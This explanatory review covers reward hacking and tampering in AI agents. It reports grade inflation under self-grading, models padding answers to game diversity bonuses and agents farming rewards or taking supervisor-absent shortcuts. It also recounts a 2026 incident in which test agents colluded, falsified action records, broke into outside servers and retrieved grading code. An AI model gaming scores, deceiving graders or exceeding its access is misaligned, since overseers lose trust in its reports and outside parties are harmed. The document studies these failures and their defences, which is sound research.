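An agent that always manipulates gets a return of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that works on the task for one step and then does whatever gives the most reward gets at most r for that step and γ/(1 − γ) afterward, so its return is lower by at least 1 − r. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, always manipulating returns 10, and working on the task first returns at most 9.8. Metoyer's button didn't meet the first condition, because it gave very little reward after the first press. A model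 that sets its own reward meets all three conditions unless its work is already perfect, since it can always give itself a reward of 1.

Africa and Ting tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three arrangements:

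- **Control.** The model does the task, and an external score is its reward.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's grade is its reward.

Under Selfgrade, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy under Control was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

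When the grades didn't set the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic, but still about 0.55 on summaries. The incentive added about 0.37 on summaries, so most of the inflation there was present without it. Some of that 0.55 may come from the scoring, because the external score, ROUGE, compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low.

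This is wireheading, but the models didn't need to understand how the reward worked. Whenever a model happened to write a higher grade, it received more reward, and training made high grades more likely. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

### Rewards for certainty

Other training methods use less direct forms of self-assessment. They aim to train models without known correct answers, which are expensive to collect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five of these methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

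| Signal | Reward for an answer |
|---|---|
| Probability | The probabilities of all its tokens, multiplied together |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average logarithm of those probabilities |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the model's predictions for each token |
| Self-certainty | How far those predictions are, on average, from giving every token equal odds |
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common among several attempts, otherwise 0 |

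He and colleagues call these self-supplied rewards intrinsic. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that classic reinforcement learning uses the same term for novelty-seeking signals such as curiosity. But a curious agent earns reward for finding what it can't predict, whereas these language models earn it for being sure, which discourages them from trying anything else.

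Language models that supply their own reward resemble Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which used the delusion box to make its own observations perfectly predictable. A language model can do this without a box because it writes the text it predicts.

These rewards often help at first. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty and the two entropy rewards. Scores generally rose for about 20 training steps and then fell, sometimes below where they started. The table shows the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a test of 500 problems.

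| Training steps | Right answers in the required format | Right answers in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early gain was entirely a matter of format. The model already knew 31 answers that it had failed to present properly, and training fixed the presentation. After that, it lost right answers. (The text of *No Free Lunch* gives the last total as 235, but the paper's own breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

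Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models stopped reconsidering. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" tend to appear where a model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, so rewarding certainty discourages them. In one model, these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of the text over 80 training steps. The exception was a model already trained on a lot of mathematics, which kept improving throughout.

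He et al. trained for longer, on about 17,000 problems. Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even when they combined all the settings that had made training more stable, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

How a model failed depended on the reward. The probability reward produced very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. The entropy rewards are averages, so the model could raise them by padding its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. Models trained on self-certainty or majority voting declined more gradually. This partly agrees with *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which found that self-certainty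 improved performance without the collapse that an entropy reward risks. He and colleagues, however, found that self-certainty only delayed the decline.

### Why the majority wins

The mechanism is easiest to see with majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. In an idealised update, the new probability is

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. In other words, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. Real training moves only part of the way, but in the same direction.

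Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of its most common answer. After ten rounds, it gives the wrong answer 99.85% of the time and the right one 0.07% of the time. If the right answer had been the most common at the start, the same process would have made the model almost always correct on that problem. Whether training helps therefore depends on whether the model is already more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

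He and colleagues checked this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

But training doesn't always collapse. It stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, and collapsed with 512 or more. The model improved on other tests even after training on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, and that sharpening can still help on other problems where the model's confidence is justified.

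Self-assessment works better when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In an experiment by He et al., a model was trained on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. It checked its own solutions in response to a separate prompt, and those judgments set its reward. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model started to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

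Stories can't be checked so simply. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification of stories began inserting non-English tokens, including stray symbols in the middle of a sentence. Their repetition score also rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58 after.

### Bonuses for surprising answers

Models can also become too certain when they train on correct answers, so researchers have tried adding curiosity. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for writing answers that it finds surprising:

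surprise B = −(average logarithm of the probabilities of the answer's tokens)

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the reward for a right or wrong answer, α scales the surprise, κ caps the bonus at a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that usually shrinks during training. B is the trajectory-level entropy reward with its sign reversed, so some researchers reward models for the same quantity that others penalise.

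Dai and colleagues added the cap because a model could otherwise earn reward for strange, low-quality text. If κ is 5 and ω is 1, a right answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.2, and a wrong answer worth −1 can earn at most −0.8. The model gets a larger bonus for unusual right answers and loses most for wrong answers it was confident about.

They tested the bonus with GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and judges each one relative to the group:

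advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

On four mathematics tests, the bonus raised the average score of the Qwen3-4B-Base model from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition with 30 questions, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 23.3%, a gain of less than one question on average. The chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%.

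The timing of the bonus mattered a great deal. When its weight never shrank, the average score was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. The bonus kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that gradually disappeared during ordinary training.

Dai and colleagues also tried a version of the ensemble idea. They used several estimates of how much reward an answer would get and rewarded the model where the estimates disagreed. Using sixteen estimates raised the average score from 46.5 to 48.6. Disagreement fell as training went on, as it should if it measures epistemic uncertainty.

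To increase variety, *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to the advantage, while *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) encourages differences between whole answers.

### How large a bonus prevents collapse?

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, combined majority voting with a bonus for rare answers:

bonus = −c × log(share of the group that gave this answer)

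If seven of eight attempts agree, each of the seven receives a reward of 1 for being in the majority and a bonus of 0.13c. The eighth receives only a bonus of 2.08c. Its total is higher when 1.95c is greater than 1, which means c must be above 0.51. For a group of G attempts near collapse, when all but one agree, the threshold for c is 1/log(G − 1).

That threshold applies when the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation of the majority rewards is about 0.33, so the division triples the advantage of agreeing. If the program adds the bonus after the division, c must be above 1.55.

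Hwang and Hwang trained a small mathematics model on 128 problems, chosen so that its most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto a single answer for 66–79% of the tracked problems after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of c = 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 1.9%. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, with 62–77% collapsed.

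| | Before training | Majority reward | Majority reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one right answer in 32 | — | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers available, but single answers were less accurate than with majority training alone. When a separate model chose among 32 answers, the untrained model did best. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single problem in an idealised model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. Such a bonus can stop a wrong majority from taking over, but something else has to identify the right answer.

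### A right answer followed by padding

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model exploited a bonus for variety. The method turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rewards a group of answers when their vectors point in different directions. For two answers with similarity s, the basic score is 1 − s², which is 0 if they mean the same thing and 1 if they are unrelated.

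The task reward for school mathematics problems depended only on the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add unrelated material. For example, after working out how many coins someone had, it went on to a multiple-choice question about powers of five. The added text made its responses differ from one another without lowering the task reward.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the bonus by the similarity between the question and the answer. The model got around this by adding material that sounded related. After calculating the length of Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

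The padding disappeared when a separate reward model judged the whole answer, but such models can also favor longer answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, because reward models learn from people who tend to rate longer answers more highly.

Padding is a form of stimulus-chasing in which the model generates the noise itself. The attempt to exclude useless variety left another kind that still earned reward, as happened with the early fixes for the noisy television problem.

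### Grid worlds in text

Language models can tamper with their reward as well as pad their answers. In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* that models trained on a series of exploitable tasks occasionally went on to rewrite their own reward code. More recent experiments have found related behaviour in models without this training.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a well-known set of safety tests for learning agents into text. The model sees a small grid drawn in symbols and a list of possible actions, but not the goal. Each test has an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

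In a world called Tomato Watering, the agent can tend plants or use a bucket that makes every plant look watered, which is a form of input tampering. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which is consistent with using the bucket.

In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini farmed this reward by stepping on and off the same arrow, and kept doing so even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the goal from the grid and completed laps.

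A good hidden score didn't always reflect good behaviour. In a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. They left out Tomato Watering, so the study doesn't show whether training increases tampering. In Boat Race, models of every size settled on the back-and-forth loop. The larger ones earned an observed reward of about 22, less than half of the roughly 50 available, with a hidden score near zero. Metoyer's agents also earned less reward than the task offered, but their behavior stayed close to random, while these models went straight for the nearest reward and never tried a full lap.

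In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut is against the rules, but the agent loses reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take it. Çağatan and Zhao treat this as a failure of exploration too, but exploring more wouldn't necessarily help, because the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent.

They tried several remedies:

- Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference.
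- A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of 2 didn't help it notice the repetition.
- An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and a weight of 0.1 made the model write nonsense.

The entropy bonus probably failed because it makes individual tokens more random. The model has to follow a different route for many steps in a row to discover that laps earn more reward. The study didn't test a bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares, which might have led the boat around the track.

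### What measures of learning might have shown

None of these studies used learning progress or information gain to detect a failure, so we can only infer what these measures would have shown.

Both measures would probably have flagged the Boat Race loop and the inflated grades. After a few rounds, the model learns nothing more from the arrow or from a grade of 1, so the reward would be high while both measures were near zero. But a model that had mastered the race or learned arithmetic perfectly would look the same. An overseer could infer from low learning that the agent had stopped exploring, but not whether it was doing its job.

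For training on confidence, the result depends on what the model has to predict. If learning progress means getting better at predicting its own text, a collapsing model would appear to be making excellent progress. Exact information gain would be close to zero during both the useful early steps and the collapse, since sampling from a known distribution is like tossing a coin whose bias is already known. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) supports this reading. It followed models through six rounds of training on their own text and found that the training changed how sharply they concentrated their probabilities far more than it changed what they knew.

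Text from outside the model would make a better test. RLP, a method from He and colleagues, rewards a model when its reasoning helps it predict the next token of text it didn't write. A model that had only become more confident should gain little from this. The test should also expose the padding, which a reward for surprise would favor even though it contains no information about the world.

Reward tampering would be harder to tell from useful exploration in Tomato Watering. The agent might learn a lot the first time it used the bucket and nothing afterwards, and it would learn to use a watering can the same way.

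The existing method closest to a novelty alarm comes from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which considers a system that generates several answers and picks the one a reward model scores highest. The method lowers the scores of answers that are unusual for the model generating them, on the grounds that the reward model is least reliable on such answers. This might catch stray symbols in a story or a sudden question about powers of five, but it would also penalise an original solution. If the generating model had already collapsed onto a wrong answer, that answer would be its most typical one and would receive almost no penalty.

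## Agents that set out to learn how they were scored

The language models in the text grid worlds exploited whatever reward they came across. In July 2026, agents taking a security test at OpenAI acted more deliberately, spending days trying to find out how the test was scored. Hundreds of them broke into another company's systems, mostly in the hope of learning more about the scoring.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own account the same day, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer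 technical report.

### A check that did not exist

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

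Some of the tasks (30–40%, according to the test's creators) are impossible, because not every flaw gives an attacker a way to the flag. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the discussion.

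On July 8, stuck agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software service. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the following days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking anything.

An agent could then have passed by submitting the flag, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked nothing else. But the agents had read the paper that introduced the test, and concluded from it that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they tried to deceive a check that OpenAI had never installed. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to detect this.

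The agents worked on three plans: swapping the program they had to attack for an easier one, falsifying the record of their actions, and interfering with the scoring itself. For this they needed to know how the scorer worked, but an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had stopped, even though this could make them fail their own task. One of these experiments revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

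The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, grew out of this research. The agents hoped to find records of other attempts at the test that would show how the scoring worked. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, then found previously unknown flaws in the platform. By July 11 they were running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began.

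### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
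| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer or get its code. For about 30, it was to find solutions or records of other attempts.

These figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and the model they used for their analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Most of the others ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had locked away by the time the investigators arrived, so they couldn't test how it would behave under different scoring and had to infer its motives from what it had written. OpenAI also chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report.

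OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it a primary driver of the incident. But it also says many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the grader. It calls this "metagaming", meaning that a model reasons about how its training or evaluation works in order to get more reward. The two accounts are compatible, since a record of a successful attempt could reveal both the solution and the scoring.

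### The agents reach the grading code

The agents' activity continued after the investigators' period ended on July 13. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. In a separate run the same day, agents based on a different unreleased model regained control of the shared software service, using material that earlier agents had left there.

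Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

Retrieving the code is much like the cleaning robot reading the file that contains its reward program. Changing evaluation settings goes further, but whether it counts as reward tampering depends on what the settings controlled. A longer time limit would make the task easier, while a lower pass mark would change how the reward is produced.

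### What the measures would have shown

Nobody has calculated learning progress or information gain for these agents, but both would almost certainly have been high. The agents discovered flaws in widely used software that its developers didn't know about, and they tested their ideas. For example, when their working environments kept restarting, they first blamed a memory shortage. They dropped that explanation when others reported restarts without a shortage, and set up a system to log when restarts happened.

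An alarm for low learning might have caught the boat going back and forth over the same arrow, but it would not have gone off here. Asking what else a discovery helps the agent predict, which would expose the encryption device, wouldn't have helped much either, because an unknown flaw in a program is useful knowledge about every copy of it. OpenAI reported several such flaws to the company that makes the shared service.

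The agents' mistake about the scorer points to another weakness of information gain, which measures how far beliefs move, whether or not they move towards the truth. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the scorer checks its method, and reading the paper raises this to 95%. Its information gain is 0.71 bits, although the new belief is wrong. If it then learned that another agent had passed with the flag alone, it would gain about 4.3 bits. But it would expect only 0.29 bits from finding out, because it is already nearly sure of the answer. An agent that chose its experiments by expected information gain might therefore never run the one that would correct its belief.

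Learning progress would have missed the mistake too, because these agents stopped running before they could observe their scores.

### From learning about the score to gaming it

It helps to separate learning about the scoring from the two things an agent can do with that knowledge.

| Step | Example from the incident | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring | Reading the paper that introduced the test | None yet |
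| Using the knowledge to do the task as intended | Working out how to reach the flag through the specified flaw | Raises it by doing the work |
| Using the knowledge to game or change the score | Working out the flag without an attack, or falsifying the record | Raises it without doing the work |

The last step covers several kinds of behaviour. An agent that submits a flag it worked out by a shortcut exploits a weak test but leaves the reward mechanism intact. Falsifying the record that a scorer reads would be input tampering, and altering the scoring program would be reward function tampering. The agents got furthest with falsifying the record. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made a command appear to return something other than its real output. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and they saw no sign that the agents had found a general way past the scorer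 by July 13.

Agents can learn during all three steps. The agents' early experiments in falsifying records would have taught them as much as honest work on the flaw, so a measure of how much an agent is learning can't show which step it has reached.

The learning step can also be harmful. The break-in at Hugging Face was mainly a search for information, and it did more damage than any of the attempts to deceive the scorer. An overseer who watched only for altered scores would have seen nothing wrong while the agents searched another company's servers. The problem was how the agents went about learning, which neither measure takes into account.

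### Testing whom a model wants to please

The transcripts show that the agents reasoned about the scorer a great deal, but not whether its approval was a goal in itself. In most tasks, a model whose goal is to help its user will behave identically to one whose goal is to satisfy the scorer, because the scorer rewards helpful work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated a model's motive to satisfy its grader from its motive to satisfy its users or developers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

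Suppose a model gives short answers 70% of the time when it believes the grader wants short answers and users want long ones. It might just prefer short answers. But if the share falls to 40% when the model believes the grader wants long answers and users want short ones, a general preference for short answers can't explain the 30-point difference. The model must be responding to what it believes the grader wants.

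The comparison between stages is the most informative part of the result because it links the change to training. A model that already favoured graders at the start of the run would not have shown this trend. But the run included no safety training to counteract the effects of reinforcement learning, so released models may behave differently. The experiment also covers only one run of one model, which is older than those in the July incident.

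Siding with a grader is also different from deceiving one. A model that gives short answers because the grader scores them higher is still meeting the grader's criteria. The ExploitGym agents believed that the scorer and the instructions both required the specified flaw, and they tried to make it look as if they had used it. A test that sets the grader's criteria against what users want wouldn't directly measure this kind of deception.

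### Why varied training might spread reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple count illustrates the idea, though the framework is more general. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts in training. In half, it uses a trick that works for only one kind of task, and in the other half it works out what the grader rewards and supplies it. Each success strengthens the strategy that produced it.

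| Kinds of task | Successes for each specialised trick | Successes for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 |

More variety divides the training among more tricks, while the general strategy benefits from every kind of task.

Doing what the designer intended is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favour seeking reward over honest work, but faulty tasks can. If the grader is accurate, both strategies succeed equally often. But if 5% of tasks can't be done as intended and still reward cheating, the reward-seeker would succeed on those too, and training would strengthen its strategy a little more each time.

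OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed the training of its research model. In one, an agent had to create a post with a particular timestamp on a test website, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine behind the site, changed the time and received the reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. This kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

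That rise fits the idea that training rewarded the behaviour, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety. Neither does the experiment on o3, which compared stages of one run. A direct test would compare runs with the same computing power, some on few kinds of task and others on many.

### Is it just good practice?

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Students ask what an exam will cover, and an agent that knows how its work will be checked can avoid failing over a detail such as the wrong file format. The ExploitGym agents also had good reason to wonder whether their tasks were possible, and their belief about the scorer was a reasonable reading of the paper. OpenAI says that finding hidden shortcuts is often what people want from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to tell useful exploration from reward tampering during training.

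This explanation accounts for the agents reading the paper, but not for much of what followed. The instructions already required them to use the specified flaw, but they tried to learn how the scorer would enforce that rule, knowledge that is mainly useful for getting round it. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued, arguing that the task was impossible and citing "peers doing it".

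Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain everything either, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. In most of the examples that Wijk and colleagues describe, the agents had little to lose because they thought they were already disqualified or were nearly out of time. But one agent with a very large budget left also agreed to stop early after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and both habits could have kept the agents going without any particular desire for a high score.

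Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish diligence from reward-seeking:

| What to look for | A diligent agent | A reward-seeking agent | The agents in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it looks for information about scoring | Asks, or reads what it has permission to read | Uses any source it can reach | Started with a public paper and went on to private servers |
| What it does when the task is impossible | Says so | Looks for another way to pass | Mostly looked for another way |
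| What it does when it sees others cheating | Tells a person | Copies them or keeps quiet | Told no one; only three to six considered it |
| What it does when instructions and score conflict | Follows the instructions | Follows the score | Tried to appear to have followed the instructions |

The July evidence mostly fits the reward-seeking column, but the agents varied. Some refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. The agents' silence is weaker evidence than it looks because the test gave them no obvious way to contact a person.

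Clearer instructions seem to make agents much less likely to break into outside systems. OpenAI later found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 during ExploitGym when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This might mean the agents had misunderstood what they were allowed to do. But a model that had learned to please its grader would also behave better if its instructions suggested that someone was judging its conduct.

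In a better experiment, researchers would tell agents at the start exactly how the scoring works and give them an easy way to report an impossible task. Diligent agents would then have little reason to investigate the scorer, and would report the tasks they couldn't do. If agents still looked for the grading code, diligence would no longer explain it. Researchers could then make the scorer accept a shortcut that the instructions forbid, tell the agents about it, and see how many use it.

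## Checking where the reward comes from

An overseer can't tell from a measure of learning whether an agent is doing its task or tampering, but could instead check how the agent's actions led to its reward. A robot may get the same reward for rewriting its mess-counting program as for sweeping a floor, but only sweeping earns the reward by removing mess.

Everitt and colleagues map these routes with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. If no path of arrows leads from a decision through the agent's reward program to a reward, the agent can't gain by changing the program, so it has no motive to tamper with it. If there is such a path, the agent might gain, but that depends on numbers that the diagram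 leaves out.

### Rocks, diamonds and two tiles

Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds. At each step,

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The reward program starts with the wrong settings, d = −1 and r = 1. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects them to d = 1 and r = −1. Two other tiles let the agent change the settings itself. Standing on one flips the sign of d, and standing on the other flips the sign of r.

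Suppose the agent can bring in one rock and one diamond. Under the starting settings, the rock alone earns 1 per step and the pair earns 0. If the agent first flips d, the pair earns 2. A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, so it sets both settings to 1 and collects the rock and the diamond. On the diagram, a path runs from the agent's decision through the settings to its later rewards.

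The remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now:

standard agent: sum of R(future state, reward function at that time)

current-reward agent: sum of R(future state, reward function now)

The current-reward agent would still count the diamond as −1 after flipping d, so bringing in the pair would be worth 0 per step to it, and it has no reason to step on the tile.

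Whether this agent accepts correction depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects that a corrected reward function would make it remove the rocks and fetch diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always pursue its present goal, it has no reason to avoid the user, who in the example then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. A designer who expects to make corrections would want the second kind of agent, although the first is better at protecting a good reward function from accidents.

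The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. Both assumptions matter for curious agents.

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. In another version of the grid, the reward program counts the diamonds in the agent's view, and one tile adds a fake diamond to that view, which the current reward function would also count. Everitt and colleagues, taking an idea from Hibbard, suggest giving the program the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of its view. This could help because an agent that has just stuck a picture on its camera can know that it is a picture.

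The reward program must then be able to read the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in the left of two squares. One version of its model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and the next version might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the old version would reward the opposite of what the designer wanted.

### A reward stored in two blocks

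Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested some of these ideas in *REALab* (2020), a 3D world in which the reward reaches the agent through objects that it can move. The program stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent receives the distance it reads as its reward. If an apple is worth 1, the program puts the second block 1 unit from the first block's original position. If the agent has dragged the first block 50 units the other way, it reads 51. Moving the first block distorts every later reward, while moving the second distorts only the next one.

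This makes tampering easy to measure, because the program can compare the value it wrote with the value the agent read. But the comparison can't distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally bumping into a block, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this world to test a two-part method. First, a supervisor rates actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating. Second, at each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other. It learns only from that rating.

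Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The agent currently works half the time and tampers the other half.

| Action | True rating | Average rating if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average rating with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With decoupling, the extra 10 is equally likely to go to either action. Both averages rise by 5, so working still leads by 1.

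In the main experiment, agents collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed values ever differed by more than 10. The table shows averages over two runs per method, or three for the standard agents, whose results varied more.

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
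|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard ways of training an agent. The agents in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so their rate shows how often agents move them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradient matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard learning came from using approval at all, because an agent that looks only one step ahead won't go out of its way to reach the blocks.

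The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It flagged every episode in which an earlier agent tampered, but an agent trained against it learned to tamper without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Suppose instead that it adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. An agent that tampers half of the time would receive an average rating of 5 for tampering and 1 for working. Working would have the higher average only if the agent tampered on fewer than one step in ten. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work when such actions are rare, but they haven't proved it. Their supervisor was also unusually good, since its ratings came from a network trained on the true reward. A human supervisor would have to judge the consequences of actions that the agent never took.

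### Screening experiences before learning from them

A more recent method puts current-reward planning into practice for ordinary learning algorithms. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, have the program screen each experience whose reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicted:

1. The program copies the agent's networks twice. It trains one copy with the new experience in its memory and the other without it.
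2. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's present estimates of reward.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

The copies need many training steps, because a single step barely changes the policy and the program then has nothing to compare.

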